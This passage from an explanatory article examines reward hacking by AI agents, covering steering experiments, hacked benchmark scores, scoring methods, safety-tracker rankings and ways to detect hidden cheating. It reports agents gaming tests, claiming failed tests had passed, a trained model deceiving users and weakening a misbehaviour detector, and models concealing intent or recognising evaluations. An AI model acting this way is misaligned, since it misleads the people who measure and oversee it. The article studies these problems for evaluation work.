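Changing the signal also changed the behaviour. On a task where Qwen cheated 97 per cent of the time, subtracting a moderate amount of the signal reduced this to 39 per cent. The model still identified the tests as contradictory, but it kept submitting honest fixes for longer. Subtracting a larger amount eliminated cheating, but only by impairing the model's understanding of its situation. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that failed tests had passed. On another task, adding the signal raised cheating from 41 to 87 per cent.

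These results are the best evidence for a causal link between failure and hacking, but they don't hold equally for every model. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was also high in runs that failed honestly. Even in Qwen, 73 per cent of the runs without cheating reached the level at which other runs cheated, so a developer couldn't use that level alone as an alarm.

When Roth and colleagues told models in the prompt that losing would lead to their replacement, hack rates barely changed, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked less. Repeated failure on a task seems to increase hacking more than a threat about the consequences of failing.

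### What hacking does to a measurement

A hacked score misleads people about what a system can do. In another of Prasad and colleagues' pilots, a Claude agent had two hours to improve a small language model, which the researchers then scored on programming problems. One run with rules against specific cheats scored 5.5 per cent. Three runs without those rules scored 4.3, 86.0 and 99.4 per cent, and the agent had cheated in the two high-scoring runs. Someone who saw only the scores could have concluded that the agent had discovered a remarkable training method.

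Finding the hacks doesn't settle how to count them. Suppose an agent attempts 50 easy tasks and honestly solves 45. It also attempts 50 hard tasks, hacks 30 and honestly solves 4 of the other 20. If it would have solved the hacked tasks at the same rate of one in five, its honest success rate over all 100 tasks would be 55 per cent. None of the obvious methods gives this figure:

| Treatment of the 30 hacks | Measured success rate |
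|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 79% |
| Count them as failures | 49% |
| Leave them out | 70% |

Counting hacked tasks as failures assumes the agent could not have solved any of them. Leaving them out, as Roth and colleagues do for their "hack-free" win rates, removes mostly hard tasks, which makes the agent look better than it is. The more hacking depends on difficulty, the larger this distortion. A developer could reduce it by rerunning the hacked tasks with the shortcut removed.

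The same uncertainty affects anyone using the scores to decide whether a system is safe to release. Counting hacks as failures could hide a dangerous ability, since an agent that chose a shortcut might have completed the task without one.

### Whether the habit spreads

Learning to game tests can affect how a model behaves elsewhere. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a 2025 experiment at Anthropic in which researchers gave a model hints about manipulating rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to deceive users about its goals. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour.

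After training on human feedback, the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in programming work, so someone judging it by its chat would have missed the problem. The misalignment spread less when the researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was allowed. Strictly prohibiting reward hacking made it spread more, perhaps because the model then learned cheating as part of a broader pattern of breaking rules.

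The researchers supplied the hints, so the experiment shows what can happen after a model learns to cheat, but not how often ordinary training produces such a model.

### Models that rarely hack

In late 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security and safety, launched a public comparison called the Frontier Hazard Tracker. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a reward-hacking rate of 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* also reports.

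These differences are evidence against the idea that capable agents will inevitably hack, because all the models faced the same scenarios and some of the most capable hacked least. Developers' training choices presumably have a large effect, though the reports don't describe what OpenAI and Anthropic did differently.

Gray Swan has commercial links with the companies it ranks. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI among Gray Swan's clients, and notes that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Its clients include the makers of the two worst performers, so the commercial links alone don't explain the ranking.

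A more serious limitation is that hack rates depend heavily on the test. Four models appeared in both Roth and colleagues' full set of games and Prasad and colleagues' data tasks:

| Model | Hack rate in games with planted cheats | Hack rate in data tasks with shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.0% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.2% | 62.2% |

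Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the best in the games but had the highest rate of the four in the data tasks. Kimi K2.5's rate in the second column is low partly because over half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among the runs that did, its rate was 46.8 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 per cent is a good result on Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, but it could therefore be a poor guide to the model's behaviour on other work.

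### Less hacking or less visible hacking

A model with a low measured rate of hacking may hack less, behave better during tests than at other times, or hack in ways that the tests don't detect. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the tracker's top model, is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned or destructive actions in realistic computer environments. But Transformer, reporting on GPT-6 Astra's safety documentation, says that the model is unusually good at recognising evaluations and harder to monitor than its predecessors. When a model recognises that it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence that it behaves well elsewhere.

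A model's written reasoning can't settle the matter either. OpenAI's 2025 research found that penalising models for stating an intention to cheat didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and led them to hide the intention. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Siegel and Turpin describe models at the company Scale that learned to exploit hints about which wrong answers would earn a reward. The models rarely mentioned the hints in their reasoning unless the researchers had specifically trained them to.

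Agents can also change what they write without changing what they do. In Prasad and colleagues' experiment, agents named the shortcut or questioned the method in 59.3 per cent of the runs that both judges considered hacking. In matched runs where the agent hacked both with and without the rule against shortcuts, the rule raised the share that openly called the method invalid from 9.7 to 26.5 per cent. Those agents still submitted the hacked result. A monitor that relied on admissions would have wrongly recorded a large change in behaviour.

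Checks on results are more informative. If nobody can pass a task honestly, every pass is a hack, whatever the agent wrote about it. Fresh data provides a similar check on tasks that agents can do. In the two BaitBench tasks where agents predicted numbers, the median error in hacked runs was about 1.0 higher on the hidden data than on the public test. In the other runs, it was only 0.012 higher. Anyone can calculate the gap between public and hidden error without a judge, but these figures don't independently confirm the AI judges' verdicts, because the judges had seen the hidden scores when they classified the runs.

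If a new model's detected hack rate falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, it may have stopped hacking or only become harder to catch. If it has stopped, the gap between its scores on public and hidden tests should nearly disappear, and it should pass almost no impossible tasks. If it has only become harder to catch, the gap should remain. Huang and colleagues recommend keeping the measurements outside the agent's control and recomputing results on data chosen to expose likely exploits. To find out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, developers would have to apply the same checks to a sample of its ordinary work.

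Someone still has to choose the fresh data. BaitBench's hidden tables contained only new sources because Prasad and colleagues had decided a good program should work on them. A shop that wanted to predict its existing customers' spending would have chosen those customers instead, and the program that looked up their past spending would have passed.
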